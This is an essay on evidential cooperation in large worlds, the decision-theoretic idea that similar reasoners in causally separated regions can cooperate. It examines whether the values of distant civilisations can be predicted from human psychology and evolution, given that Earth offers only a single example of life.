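# How far the values and institutions of distant cooperating civilisations can be predicted from one example of evolved life

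## Cooperation between civilisations that can never meet

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is a proposal in decision theory that agents in parts of the universe too far apart ever to exchange a signal can still benefit one another, because agents who reason alike tend to choose alike. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) introduced it under the name multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR). To take part, an agent has to promote the values of distant strangers, and so has to know roughly what those values are. Humans have little evidence about this, because they know of only one inhabited planet, and all known life on it descends from a common ancestor. Judging how far that one example can be used to predict what other civilisations value, and how they organise themselves, requires biology, history and moral psychology.

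The literature on evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is small. Some of it comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation concerned with reducing suffering, though ECL is not currently one of its research priorities. CLR's *Overview* of the subject lists a modest number of papers and posts from 2017 to 2025.

### The donation game

The argument for cooperating without contact goes back to a game that the cognitive scientist Hofstadter (1985) played by letter with twenty people. In Oesterheld's version, which has simpler payoffs, twenty players receive the same letter and must answer C (cooperate) or D (defect) without talking to each other. Answering C adds $2 to every other player's payoff, while answering D adds $5 to the player's own. Each player cares only about their own bank balance, and they learn from the letter that the organiser picked them because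 they think in similar ways about odd problems like this one.

If all twenty cooperate, each receives 19 × $2 = $38. If all defect, each receives $5. A lone defector among cooperators receives the most, $43, and a lone cooperator among defectors receives nothing.

Suppose k of the other nineteen players play C. A player who also plays C receives 2k dollars, and a player who plays D receives 2k + 5. Playing D pays $5 more whatever k is, and one player's choice has no effect on k. Under causal decision theory, which rates an act by what it causes, D is therefore the right choice. If all twenty players reason this way, each receives $5, when each could have received $38 if all had played C.

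The case for C is easiest to see if the other nineteen players are exact copies of the first, in exactly the same circumstances. If they decide deterministically, they must all make the same choice, so the payoffs of $43 and $0 are impossible and the first player is choosing between $38 and $5. Small differences hardly change this. If one copy has forgotten a childhood memory or received the letter in another typeface, the first player should still expect it to make the same choice. Evidential decision theory, which rates an act by the outcome one can expect given that one performs it, favours C in such cases, as do several newer theories. Hofstadter uses the term superrationality for choosing to cooperate because similar reasoners facing the same problem are likely to make the same choice.

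To many people it sounds like magic. Hofstadter answered with a sum. A child who divides 507 by 13, gets 49, checks the work and corrects it to 39 will now expect the other children's papers to show 39 as well. Nobody supposes that the papers changed. The child has learned what the calculation yields, and the others were doing the same calculation. When he tried the game on real people, with payoffs of $57 each for universal cooperation and $19 for universal defection, fourteen defected and six cooperated, and at least two of the cooperators gave reasons that had nothing to do with superrationality. (One did not want to go on record in an international journal as a defector.)

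Many philosophers side with the fourteen. The usual test case is Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box that holds a small, certain sum. A reliable predictor has already put a large sum in the closed box, but only if it foresaw that the player would take that box alone. Taking both boxes is the causal answer. In a survey of professional philosophers by Bourget and Chalmers, published in 2014, about 30 per cent chose both boxes and about 20 per cent chose one, and specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both. Fourny (2017) connects the two-box answer with the assumption that an agent's choice is independent of the past, which underlies Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept of game theory.

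Another well-known worry is that reasoning from correlations leads to foolish choices in medical cases. Oesterheld discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of a gene that causes throat abscesses and also disposes people to chew gum, which protects against them. Among carriers, 89 per cent of chewers and 99 per cent of abstainers die of abscesses; among everyone else the figures are 8 and 11 per cent. Chewing is evidence of having the gene, but giving it up raises the risk of death with or without the gene. Oesterheld replies that the correlation there comes from a gene that influences the choice, whereas two similar reasoners correlate because they are carrying out the same reasoning, and that one can consistently act on shared reasoning while ignoring shared genes. That seems right, but it will not convince a committed causal theorist. No experiment could, because if a player cooperates with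 a copy and wins, the critic will point out that the copy would have cooperated anyway. The rest of the argument depends on accepting Oesterheld's reply.

### How much correlation is enough

Real agents are not copies, so one needs to know how much similarity will do. Take two agents who can each either help the other or keep a smaller reward. Let c be the cost of helping, meaning the reward given up, and let b be the benefit to whoever receives help. Write P(C|C) for the probability that the other agent cooperates given that one cooperates oneself, and P(C|D) for the probability that it cooperates given that one defects. An agent that cooperates can expect

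P(C|C) × b

and an agent that defects can expect

P(C|D) × b + c,

since it keeps its reward for certain and may receive help all the same. Cooperating is better when the first quantity exceeds the second, which rearranges to

b > c / (P(C|C) − P(C|D)).

The difference in the denominator is the decision correlation, which is how much more likely the second agent is to cooperate given that the first does than given that the first does not. If the correlation is perfect, the difference is 1 and helping is worthwhile whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. If each agent is 80 per cent likely to do whatever the other does, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the difference is 0.6, and the benefit must exceed 5/3 of the cost. Giving up $3 then makes sense only if the help the other agent might give is worth more than $5. As the difference approaches zero, the required benefit grows without limit.

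By the same arithmetic, the donation game requires a weaker correlation. The cooperation of the nineteen others is worth $38 in total and defecting is worth $5, so a decision correlation of 5/38, or about 0.13, with each of them is enough to justify cooperating. The required correlation falls as the number of players grows.

Correlation is also easily destroyed by information about what others will choose. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who has learned to predict the replies in Hofstadter's games almost perfectly, and who tells a player on the way to the letterbox that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect. The player's own choice then provides hardly any further evidence about the others' choices, so the reason to cooperate is gone, unless the player had a policy of ignoring such news. People on Earth usually know a good deal about how others behave, which is one reason Oesterheld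 thinks superrationality matters little between neighbours. Nobody can observe what distant civilisations choose, so the correlation can survive there, but being ignorant of their values as well does not help.

### A very large universe

ECL rests on the cosmological premise that a great many agents exist. In the simplest version, space extends far beyond the region from which light has had time to reach Earth, perhaps without end. Oesterheld cites the physicist Max Tegmark, who in 2003 called the infinite version the simplest and most popular cosmological model available. Eternal inflation, a theory that postulates many universes with differing physical constants, would also provide enough agents. So would the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which between 10 and 50 per cent of physicists have endorsed in informal polls. ECL requires only one of these to be true, and this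 literature uses "multiverse" for all of them, including infinite space.

Large numbers make up for weak correlations. Suppose 99.99 per cent of all agents have never thought about superrationality and do not correlate with humans on this decision at all, but a billion agents remain, each 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate given that a human reasoner does. Cooperating is then evidence of ten million additional cooperators. Someone who gives the premise only even odds may still want to act on it, since their decision matters far more if it is true, although this would not persuade a person who cares about average welfare across the universe. An infinite universe raises another difficulty. CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, a short introduction to the idea, notes that if total value is already infinite, every act may seem to rank equally, but the same problem threatens any ethics that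 adds up value across the world.

Having more potential cooperators does not by itself make cooperation worthwhile, because the losses grow along with the gains. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, shows this with a game-theoretic model. When an agent compromises, the agents whose choices correlate with its own compromise too. Some of them share its values, and their compromise is a loss by those values. In a large universe the effect of the agent's own single act is negligible. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile only if the gains from cooperators with other values exceed the losses from like-valued agents who now divide their efforts, with each group weighted by how common it is. If everyone shared the same values, there would be nothing to trade. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, suspects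 that agents correlate mainly with those who share their values, which would weaken the case for cooperating.

Oesterheld expects reasoning and values to be less closely linked than that. A decision theory specifies how an agent should pursue its goals, whatever they are. For example, twenty sadists playing the donation game for hours of torture instead of dollars would have the same reason to cooperate.

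The agent one helps also need not be the agent who helps in return. Suppose six players sit in a ring, and each can either give $5 to the next player or keep $2. Nobody can repay their benefactor directly. If all six reason alike, each still does better by giving, because a player who gives can expect the player behind them to give too. A civilisation taking part in ECL therefore needs to find values that it can promote well from its position, but it does not need to identify its own benefactors.

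### One goal for every cooperator

In the donation game cooperation was a letter on a card. For civilisations it has to be a policy, and Oesterheld's candidate is that each cooperator promotes, in its own region, a compromise utility function: the weighted sum of all cooperators' values. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much an agent wants it. If the cooperators have utility functions u₁ to uₙ, the compromise has the form

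U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where the w's are the weights. The form follows from a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. Roughly, if the compromise must never rank one prospect below another that no cooperator likes better, it has to be a weighted sum. Provided that each agent's utility is itself a sum of contributions from separate regions, every civilisation can work on its own region without coordinating with anyone.

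Treutlein shows that all cooperators have to maximise the same weighted sum of utilities, or they will miss some outcome that would be better for one of them and worse for none. The weights are hard to choose because multiplying an agent's utility function by 100 leaves its preferences unchanged but makes them count 100 times as much in the sum. The utilities therefore need a common scale, and no scale is obviously the fair one. Oesterheld wants weights that give every cooperator the same expected gain, and he regards some statistical ways of rescaling utilities as promising. Treutlein objects that rescaling can leave an agent worse off than with no compromise, and prefers the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would have had without agreement.

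Both approaches take the utility functions as given, but in practice these functions would be guesses. Oesterheld accepts that vague, qualitative descriptions of other agents' values will lead to a vague, qualitative compromise. He adds that a value system with a high weight may still have little influence on what anyone does, because nobody is sure of its content.

### Five preconditions

Some agents could not gain from such an arrangement however well they reasoned. Oesterheld gives five conditions that an agent must meet if it is to reap the gains from compromise:

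1. It cares at least to some extent about states of the world, as opposed to only its own mental states or actions.
2. It cares about what happens in regions where other cooperators may live.
3. Other superrational reasoners can infer and understand its values in sufficient detail.
4. They have some power to promote those values.
5. Their doing so produces gains, so that all are better off than without cooperation.

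The second condition involves an agent's far values, meaning what it wants for distant places and strangers rather than for its own surroundings. Oesterheld imagines a species, the Namuhs, who reason impeccably about acausal cooperation but care only about Namuhs. The physics of our region does not permit Namuhs to exist, so nobody here can do anything for them. His example for the fourth condition is a civilisation of mathematicians who care only about new mathematical knowledge and are so good at producing it that outsiders have nothing to offer. For the fifth, he imagines a queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples, each with a hundred tons of steel. Any steel that one uses on the other's behalf is lost to their own goal.

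It is fairly easy to imagine that many agents care about distant events, can be helped and have something to gain. The third condition, that someone can find out what they want, is much less obviously met. The thought experiments hide this difficulty by stipulation, since every player in the donation game knows that the others would like more money, whereas civilisations that can never meet receive no message telling them what the others want.

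Not knowing what the other civilisation wants raises the benefit needed to justify cooperating. Suppose that an attempt to help matches what the recipient wants with probability q, and otherwise does neither good nor harm. The other side is guessing too, so the expected benefit of its help is q × b, and the condition for cooperating becomes b > c / (q × (P(C|C) − P(C|D))). If the guesses are never right, no benefit is large enough. With the earlier probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and guesses that are right half the time, the benefit must exceed 10/3 of the cost instead of 5/3.

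Oesterheld claims that there is at least weak evidence about extraterrestrial morality, mostly from the evolution of morality and of cultures, though he does not claim that a detailed account is available. He observes that people who cannot describe even their own values precisely still manage to help one another. An agent that cannot infer others' values itself can, he suggests, try to influence future agents who will be able to. CLR asks for less, holding that a crude model of some likely goals is enough to begin with. It argues that the value systems found on Earth can provide such a model, since substantial parts of the multiverse will probably resemble what can be studied here. But a single example cannot show whether they resemble it in the respects that shape values.

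### Three grades of prediction

"Knowing what distant civilisations value" can mean several things, and the evidence for one may be useless for another.

The least demanding knowledge is that certain kinds of value are common among cooperators. An example would be that many of them want less suffering, or want agents to deal honestly with each other. From this, a civilisation can identify some of the terms that belong in the weighted sum, but not how large they are.

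The frequency of a concern is how common it is among cooperators, for instance whether nine in ten care about suffering or one in ten. Frequencies matter whenever two concerns compete for the same resources, and they also affect whether cooperating is worthwhile. In one of Treutlein's examples, two types of agent divide resources between their goals, with diminishing (square-root) returns. As each type lowers its estimate of how common the other is, the gains from trade fall roughly with the square of that estimate, so halving it leaves about a quarter of the gains. If returns diminish faster, the gains fall more slowly.

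Knowing the particulars would mean knowing what one given civilisation values or what its institutions are, such as who may own land, how it settles disputes, and whether it has anything like marriage or a state. Institutions can matter to ECL in their own right, because agents may care how distant societies conduct themselves. Most people who refuse to kill or lie would also like others not to, and Oesterheld's example of a gift to other value systems is a society whose members trade, do science, make art and treat each other well. But such wishes can be widespread, and then they count as broad concerns. A cooperator does not need to find its own benefactors, so it can start without knowing the particulars of any one civilisation, as long as it can benefit values that many of them hold.

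## The case that their values can be roughly predicted

Oesterheld argues that educated guesses about the values of distant civilisations can yield a usable model, though he does not expect anyone to produce a complete account of extraterrestrial morality. He grants that people currently know far too little to say whether cooperation with these civilisations counts for or against mass surveillance or the death penalty.

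A few parts of such a model already look fairly safe. Extraterrestrials will on the whole care less than humans do about the Bible or the United States, although in a large enough universe some will care about them a lot. Many probably want some other agents' preferences to be satisfied, because evolution can favour helping those who can help in return. People can also sometimes tell that their own values are extreme. Oesterheld, who is mostly a utilitarian, thinks utilitarians are extreme in caring only about welfare, since most superrational reasoners presumably care about many other things too. A utilitarian who takes part in ECL should therefore give some weight to other concerns, even before knowing exactly what they are.

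Even broad guesses like these are useful, because the compromise utility function adds up the cooperators' values and so gives more weight to those that many of them share. Suppose there are ten cooperators with equal weights. Each gives half its concern to welfare, which all ten value, and half to a tradition of its own, which the other nine don't value. In the weighted sum, welfare has a weight of 1/2 and each tradition has a weight of 1/20. If a resource could advance either welfare or one tradition by the same amount, using it for welfare does ten times as much good by the standard of the compromise. A cooperator can work this out without knowing what the traditions are.

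Oesterheld thinks this argument for favouring shared concerns is persuasive but weaker than it looks. Real preferences may not be simple sums. Most people, for instance, probably care almost exclusively about their own well-being until it reaches some threshold. Some agents may also have no shared concerns, and they lose when resources move away from their private concerns. But local attachments often have about as many opponents as supporters (he mentions Marxism and Islam), so it is unclear whether the compromise would favour them at all.

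### Studying human values

To learn what superrational reasoners value, Oesterheld looks at humans in general, assuming that such reasoners mostly resemble the civilisations they come from. One could instead ask only the people who accept superrationality what they want for distant civilisations, but they are few, and accidents of history may have shaped their values. Using the wider sample also lets him draw on psychology, which has several existing inventories of human values, such as moral foundations theory.

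Perhaps only a small fraction of superrational reasoners are anything like humans. Most could be artificial intelligences or whole brain emulations, which are biological brains copied into software. Many of the evolved ones could also be very different from us. We can't learn how many reasoners unlike us there are from a survey of humans, however large.

### Modelling what produces values

Another approach is to study the processes that give agents their values. On conventional views of physics, almost every inhabitant of the multiverse either evolved or descends from something that evolved. In principle, someone could work out which values are common without looking at human values, if they understood how natural selection shapes preferences, how cultures then change them, and what happens to them when a civilisation builds emulations or superintelligent AI.

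Grudges illustrate this reasoning. Most organisms have some way of avoiding harm and finding food, but a desire for retaliation is useful only to an animal that lives among others, remembers what they did and can recognise the culprit. Grudges are therefore likely among social species with good memories, on any planet, and unlikely among solitary ones. The same reasoning suggests that preferences evolve separately, in response to different problems, and are unlikely to form a coherent whole, so Oesterheld expects the moral intuitions of other civilisations to be as messy as those of humans.

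Some civilisations may destroy themselves before they can shape their part of the universe, and others may choose never to leave their planet. If so, predictions should give these civilisations' values less weight than a simple count of civilisations would.

Oesterheld believes that a good enough model of these processes would be enough to map values throughout the multiverse. He also thinks that predicting their outcomes is probably very difficult. A chain of such predictions is no more reliable than its least reliable step, because an error about natural selection carries over into the account of culture, and from there into the predicted values of a civilisation's machines.

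### Testing human attitudes against evolution

He proposes combining the two approaches by starting from human values and asking which of them biological and cultural evolution would systematically favour. Those values are probably common in the multiverse, while any that humans acquired by coincidence are probably rare.

Retaliation does well on this test, for the reasons just given, while devotion to one particular scripture does badly because it depends on who wrote what, and when. Other attitudes fall in between, such as valuing eternal flames. In a footnote, Oesterheld guesses that this value is far more common across the multiverse than most religions or tribal attachments, but less common than a concern for welfare, freedom or justice. His guess illustrates the kind of result the test would give, which is a rough ranking of human concerns by how widely they recur.

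The combination is easier than modelling alone, because nobody has to derive a morality from first principles. It also improves on a survey of humans, which cannot separate what is typical of evolved minds from what is peculiar to one species. But Oesterheld himself warns that it can drift into "just-so stories", plausible evolutionary explanations that nobody has tested. Anyone who starts from a human attitude and looks for reasons why selection might favour it will usually find some. One can explain generosity to strangers by saying that it builds a reputation, or hostility to them by saying that it protects the group. Either explanation sounds reasonable once we know the attitude, but neither would have let us predict it.

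Wishful thinking makes this worse, because people know the arguments for what they already believe best. Oesterheld discusses this danger for idealised values, the values someone would hold after learning and reflecting more. He is tempted to think that environmentalists would favour intervening in nature if they understood how much wild animals suffer. But he imagines environmentalists elsewhere using the same reasoning to conclude that he would want nature left alone if he had spent more time appreciating its beauty. He suggests calling it "superrationalizing" when people use cooperation to justify what they wanted to do anyway.

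Sorting a list of human attitudes, however carefully, can only remove items from it, so this procedure will also miss any value that many civilisations hold but that has never occurred to a human. Oesterheld says that superrational reasoners will need some way of coming up with moral values not found on Earth, but he does not offer one.

### Why only far values count

Humans can act only in their own region, so they need to predict only what a distant civilisation wants for regions like this one, which Oesterheld calls its far values. This is a smaller task than predicting everything the civilisation wants, because its wishes for its own surroundings, which humans cannot affect, are irrelevant.

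Near and far values can differ sharply. Many people who favour legalising cannabis would be uncomfortable if their daughter or best friend began smoking it regularly. A civilisation hoping to please them from a great distance should legalise the drug and ignore their feelings about their families. Humans can likewise ignore how extraterrestrials want their own friends to behave. But far values do not have to be moral. If someone would like distant civilisations to be fascinating, and this wish would guide their choices, it counts as a far value, as does their wish that nobody there should suffer.

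Almost nobody has studied what people want for alien civilisations. Oesterheld tries to fill the gap with construal level theory, which the psychologists Trope and Liberman developed. According to the theory, people think more abstractly about things that are psychologically distant, which can mean far away in time or space, involving people unlike themselves, or unlikely to happen. When a wedding is a year away, people think about the couple's love for each other. The day before, they think about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony.

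If people use the same abstract style of thinking for every kind of distance, then research on how they think about the far future is also evidence about how they would think about faraway planets. And since abstract thinking keeps the central features of a situation and drops the details, the values people apply to distant things should be easier to satisfy with a rough model than the values they apply to nearby ones.

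The theory also gives a reason to expect the same pattern in other species. Trope and Liberman argue that abstract thinking evolved to represent distant objects, whose details may change but whose essential properties persist. Many animals can survive by dealing only with what is immediately around them, but making specialised tools, domesticating plants and living in large groups require thinking about what is absent. If this is right, a species that builds a civilisation will need some capacity for abstract thought, and perhaps its values will also change with distance.

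Oesterheld leaves open the possibility that the gap between near and far values is a mistake that people would correct on reflection. In some experiments, thinking abstractly led people to rely more on their values and less on social pressure, but he notes that abstract thinking may simply make them more hypocritical and tends to go with overconfidence.

### What people want for society in 2050

Oesterheld's most concrete evidence comes from *Collective futures* (Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, 2013). Across eight studies, Bain and colleagues asked 595 people to imagine society in 2050 after some change. Depending on the study, people had mitigated climate change, relaxed abortion laws or legalised marijuana, or a particular religious group had gained power. Participants rated how this society would differ from today's in its problems and development (crime, inequality, education, technology),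 in people's character (warmth, competence, morality), and in people's values. The researchers then compared these ratings with participants' current attitudes, such as whether they intended to act on climate change or would vote for a Muslim politician.

The imagined futures were mixed. Participants thought a more atheist society would be less friendly than today's but more competent, while one with legal marijuana would be less friendly and less competent. Yet only one dimension consistently went with support for a change across all these contexts. People supported a change if they expected it to make society more benevolent, meaning that people would be warmer and more moral. Whether they expected more crime or better technology made a difference in a few contexts at most. (Oesterheld counts competence as part of benevolence, but Bain and colleagues defined benevolence as warmth and morality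 alone.)

If this holds for other evolved species, they would care more about whether humans are kind and honest than about whether humans are rich or technologically advanced. Many people who want to do good with limited means aim at welfare directly, so this prediction would change what they do. Oesterheld knows of no explicit discussion in moral philosophy of such a "virtue consequentialism", which ranks outcomes by how virtuous the people in them are.

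He treats the result as illustrative and does not think it should change anyone's actions much for now, for several reasons. The studies did not ask participants how much total or average welfare they expected in 2050, so they may have cared about kindness only because kind people make each other happier. Benevolence is also vague, and a devout Jain and a devout Salafist Muslim would probably disagree about what it requires. Findings in social psychology often fail to replicate, and people may think about alien civilisations differently from how they think about the future of their own.

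The study's design gives two more reasons for caution. An association between expecting a kinder society and supporting a policy does not show which came first, since someone who already wants legal marijuana may picture a kinder 2050 for that reason. Also, 2050 was less than forty years away when the study came out. Many participants could expect that they or their children would live in that society, which makes it a poor stand-in for a planet that no human will ever see.

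### The trouble with construal level theory

To extend conclusions about the year 2050 to other planets, Oesterheld relies on the claim that people think about all distant things in a similar, abstract way. Later evidence counts against this claim.

*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) tested the theory with 11,775 participants in 78 laboratories across 27 countries and regions. Each participant read a list of everyday actions and chose a concrete or an abstract description of each. "Locking a door", for instance, could be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". Some participants imagined the actions as close and others as distant, and the theory predicts that the distant group will choose abstract descriptions more often. Two of the four tests repeated well-known experiments from 1998 and 2006, which had 32 and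 68 participants, and the other two adapted the same design to other kinds of distance. The effect sizes below are differences between the distant and close groups, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect.

| Kind of distance | Distant condition, compared with close | Original effect | Effect found by Calderon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Acting next year, not tomorrow | 0.92 | 0.08 |
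| Space | Moving to a distant city, not one's own | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Likelihood | Helping with a move that has a 5% chance of happening, not 95% | No original | 0.03 |
| Social | A dissimilar person acting, not a similar one | No original | −0.27 |

The average participant chose 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19 when imagining next year and 9.09 when imagining tomorrow. Social distance had the opposite of the predicted effect, apparently because the abstract descriptions were more flattering and participants gave them to people like themselves. The effect disappeared once Calderon and colleagues corrected for this. In separate checks, people rated the distant conditions as much more distant than the close ones, so weak manipulations do not seem to explain the results. The effects did not vary noticeably between countries.

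*Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), presented at a conference, repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies with two and a half times as many participants, 6,513 in total. Nineteen of the 20 failed to replicate.

The experiments on moral judgement are the most relevant to far values. One team reported in 2008 that people judge distant wrongdoing more harshly, and distant good deeds more favourably, than near ones. Another team reached the opposite conclusion in 2012. Žeželj and Jokić (2014), in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, tried to resolve the disagreement with four larger studies. They found no systematic effect of distance in time, but the effect of social distance agreed with the 2008 result.

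The theory still has defenders, who object in a commentary, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, that many participants in the 78-laboratory study were inattentive, that some translations changed the meaning of the materials, and that some manipulations of distance were weak or confusing. They also report a reanalysis and a new experiment that both show an effect of distance in time. Inattention is a fair concern, as about 17 per cent of the participants failed a question about what they had just been asked to imagine. But when Calderon and colleagues left those participants out, their estimates hardly changed. An effect of time alone would also not be enough for Oesterheld's purpose, because he needs distance in space and the strangeness of the beings concerned to change people's thinking in the same way.

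Part of Oesterheld's case still holds. Far values matter because the cooperators are far away, which doesn't depend on the psychology of abstraction, and some people do want different things at a distance than at home, like the parent who wants cannabis legal but not in the house. But he loses the main reason for treating a study about 2050 as evidence about other planets. He also has less support for the argument that other civilisations have far values like ours, and for the hope that far values are simple enough to model roughly. The 78-laboratory study did not test whether abstract thinking changes what people value, so it may still be true that it weakens concern for loyalty, authority and purity, as research he cites suggests. But there is no longer much reason to suppose that thinking about a distant galaxy makes people think abstractly.

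Researchers could narrow the gap fairly easily by asking people what they want for civilisations they will never meet. This would be more direct than inferring their preferences from attitudes to marijuana in 2050, though the answers would still come from only one species.

### Should everyone just promote their own values?

Oesterheld says that many people have asked him in conversation why anybody should act on evidence this thin. They argue that nobody will ever be certain enough of how common some other value system is, so in practice we should spend our resources on our own values, which we at least know somebody holds.

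Part of his answer is that some ways of helping require no knowledge of others' values, as long as somebody can find out those values later. His main reply is that we do not know how common our own values are either. By the argument for ECL, a cooperator does best by promoting the compromise utility function, even when its contents are uncertain. This uncertainty would support promoting only one's own values only if they were the one part of the compromise anyone could be sure of. Someone who grew up on a planet where everyone shared the same values might reasonably believe that, but people on Earth disagree about what matters, and whatever value system a person holds, others are probably about as common.

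Uncertainty by itself does not favour one's own values. Suppose a woman thinks that her values and her neighbour's each have an even chance of having a weight of 0.02 in the compromise, and otherwise have a weight of zero. Because the compromise is a weighted sum, only the expected weights matter, and both are 0.01. If returns grow with the square root of effort, one unit of effort devoted to her own values contributes 0.01, while half a unit devoted to each set of values contributes 2 × 0.01 × √0.5, or about 0.014. Splitting her effort is therefore about 40 per cent better.

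The calculation assumes that she has equal reason to expect both sets of values elsewhere, and here Oesterheld takes the variety of values on Earth as a guide to their variety in the universe. It is a good guide in one respect, since even one planet is enough to show that evolution does not always lead intelligent beings to one's own values. A single species with a common biology has produced many value systems.

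The differences among humans are a poor guide to which values exist elsewhere. Observing one civilisation shows how its members differ from each other, but not how much civilisations differ. Everything humans have valued may be a small part of what evolved beings value. In that case, the woman's neighbour represents distant cooperators no better than she does, and dividing her efforts between his or her values and her own would benefit hardly anyone far away. She still could not conclude that her own values are especially common. But if she has almost no chance of guessing what strangers want, cooperation is not worth the effort. She would then go back to promoting her own values, for a reason that Oesterheld's reply does not address.

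She may also have slightly better evidence that the compromise includes her own values than that it includes her neighbour's. The compromise includes only the values of superrational reasoners. If she is one and her neighbour is not, at least one such reasoner holds her values, while perhaps none holds her neighbour's. How much this matters depends on whether reasoners who accept superrationality tend to hold particular values, and Oesterheld and DiGiovanni disagree about that.

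The reply therefore works best for values that evolution would tend to produce on many planets, since that gives us independent reason to expect them elsewhere. For any other human value, it shows only that the objector's own values are no more likely to be found elsewhere.

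## The case that one example of life supports few conclusions

The human values most useful for cooperation are those that evolution would tend to produce on many planets. Identifying them requires generalising from Earth, where humans, oaks and bacteria all descend from a last universal common ancestor and so count as a single example. Philosophers of biology call this the N = 1 problem, and Cleland (2019), in *Challenges for a Universal Theory of Life*, considers it the most significant challenge facing any such theory.

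Studying millions of species does not help if they resemble each other because they are related. Nearly every known organism uses the same genetic code to turn DNA sequences into proteins. If bacteria and oaks had originated separately, this would be good evidence that life elsewhere uses the code too. But they inherited it from a common ancestor, so it is evidence only about that ancestor. Mariscal (2015), in Dick's *The Impact of Discovering Life Beyond Earth*, points out that many earlier naturalists did not have this difficulty because they thought life regularly arises from non-living matter. Each new origin would then be a fresh test of any generalisation. The sample shrank to one in the nineteenth century, when Pasteur discredited spontaneous generation and Darwin argued for common descent.

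Cleland adds that there are scientific reasons to think life on Earth may be unrepresentative. Biochemists have established that life could differ significantly from the familiar kind at the molecular level, and astrobiologists have explored how compounds based on elements other than carbon might support metabolism and reproduction. A feature can therefore be present in all life on Earth and absent elsewhere. This does not show that values vary as much as chemistry could, since creatures made of different molecules might face the same social problems.

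### Generalising without a second sample

Mariscal accepts that we have only one example, but he denies that this makes generalising hopeless. He thinks we should judge a generalisation by why it holds. For example, as a cell grows, its volume increases faster than its surface area, so a cell that is too large cannot take in enough through its surface to supply itself. This limit follows from geometry, so it would also apply to cells on any other planet.

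Biological claims can rest on logic and probability, the laws of physics and chemistry, the principles of evolution, a planet's starting conditions, later accidents of history, or conditions that happen to hold at the time. A claim applies only as widely as the least general thing it rests on. Mariscal therefore reserves the term "universal biology" for claims that rest on evolutionary principles and not on accidents of Earth's history.

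The genetic code fails this test. Francis Crick argued in 1968 that all organisms share it because, once they depended on it, almost any change would have put the wrong amino acids into existing proteins and killed many organisms. Life with a different start could have settled on a different code. The claim that heredity must be digital, meaning that it uses discrete symbols like the letters of an alphabet, does better. If someone photocopies a poem and keeps copying each new copy, specks accumulate until nobody can read it, but a text copied letter by letter can last indefinitely. Mariscal argues that this case for digital heredity does not depend on anything peculiar to Earth, though he grants that some inheritance on Earth seems to be analogue and leaves it to biologists to defend particular generalisations.

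Cleland doubts that anyone can do this kind of reasoning reliably. She imagines a scientist trying to work out the essential features of mammals by studying only zebras. The scientist might conclude that all mammals have hooves and stripes, and might disregard mammary glands because only half of the zebras have them. Mariscal replies that mammals are a bad test case because only a common origin unites them, and that the scientist could still infer that similar creatures under similar ecological pressures would have corresponding adaptations.

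That seems right, but it doesn't answer Cleland's main worry. She compares biologists to alchemists who classed certain strong acids as kinds of water because they were clear, liquid and good at dissolving things. Studying what these liquids had in common would never have revealed what water is. Similarly, an argument that seems to rest on evolution alone may depend on some fact particular to life on Earth that nobody has noticed, because nobody has seen life without it.

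Mariscal's examples concern heredity, energy and ecology (large predators are rare, for instance, because of how energy passes along the food chain). None concerns minds or morals, but we can apply his test to values too. The earlier argument about grudges passes it because it doesn't depend on any accident of Earth's history. But the argument gives us a reason to expect grudges on a planet only if it has social animals with good memories, and no way to estimate how many planets do.

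A trait can also be a good solution without being the only one. Mariscal cites an estimate that the genetic code is more robust than 99.97 per cent of the alternatives, but that thousands of other possible codes would do equally well. A human rule for sharing food or punishing thieves might similarly be one of thousands that work. Mariscal's reply therefore supports some broad, conditional predictions about values, but we cannot use it to estimate how common any particular value is.

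### What a single observation is worth

People normally estimate how common a trait is by counting how often it appears in a sample. Let p be the share of civilisations that have some trait, such as a norm against lying to strangers. Suppose someone considers every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely, so their average estimate is 1/2. They then observe one randomly chosen civilisation and find that it has the trait.

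Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, tells her to multiply the prior probability of each value of p by the probability of the observation if that value is correct. Here, that probability is p itself. After rescaling so that the total is 1, her new probability density is 2p, and her average estimate is

∫₀¹ p × 2p dp = 2/3.

The probability that the share is below x is now x². Setting x² equal to 0.025 and 0.975 gives a 95 per cent interval from about 0.16 to 0.99.

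She can now put the chance that most civilisations have the trait at 3/4, and the chance that fewer than a tenth of them do at only 1 per cent. But she still can't tell whether a fifth of them have it or nearly all do. Whether such a rough estimate is useful depends on what she has to decide.

Her answer also depends on what she believed before the observation. A friend who thinks most traits are rare might give equal probability to each tenfold range between one in a million and one. His average estimate would start at about 0.07. After the same observation, he would consider every share above one in a million equally likely, which is almost exactly what she believed before it. A larger sample would bring their estimates closer. If ten civilisations picked at random all had the trait, her 95 per cent interval would start at 0.72 and his at 0.69.

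### When the observation could not have come out differently

These calculations assume that our civilisation was picked at random, but we could only have observed a history that produced observers. The resulting bias is called an observation selection effect. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter gives an analogy in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (Carter, 1983). Someone is losing wheat from a barn and wants to know whether mice or rats are to blame. He sets a mousetrap, which is too small to catch a rat, and catches a mouse. He would almost certainly have caught a mouse first whichever animal was taking most of the wheat, so the catch is no evidence of which one it was.

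Carter argues that the existence of life on Earth gives no reason to prefer the hypothesis that life is common on habitable planets to the hypothesis that it is extremely rare. The first habitable planet that any observers examine will be their own, and it will have life on it, so the observation has a probability of 1 on both hypotheses.

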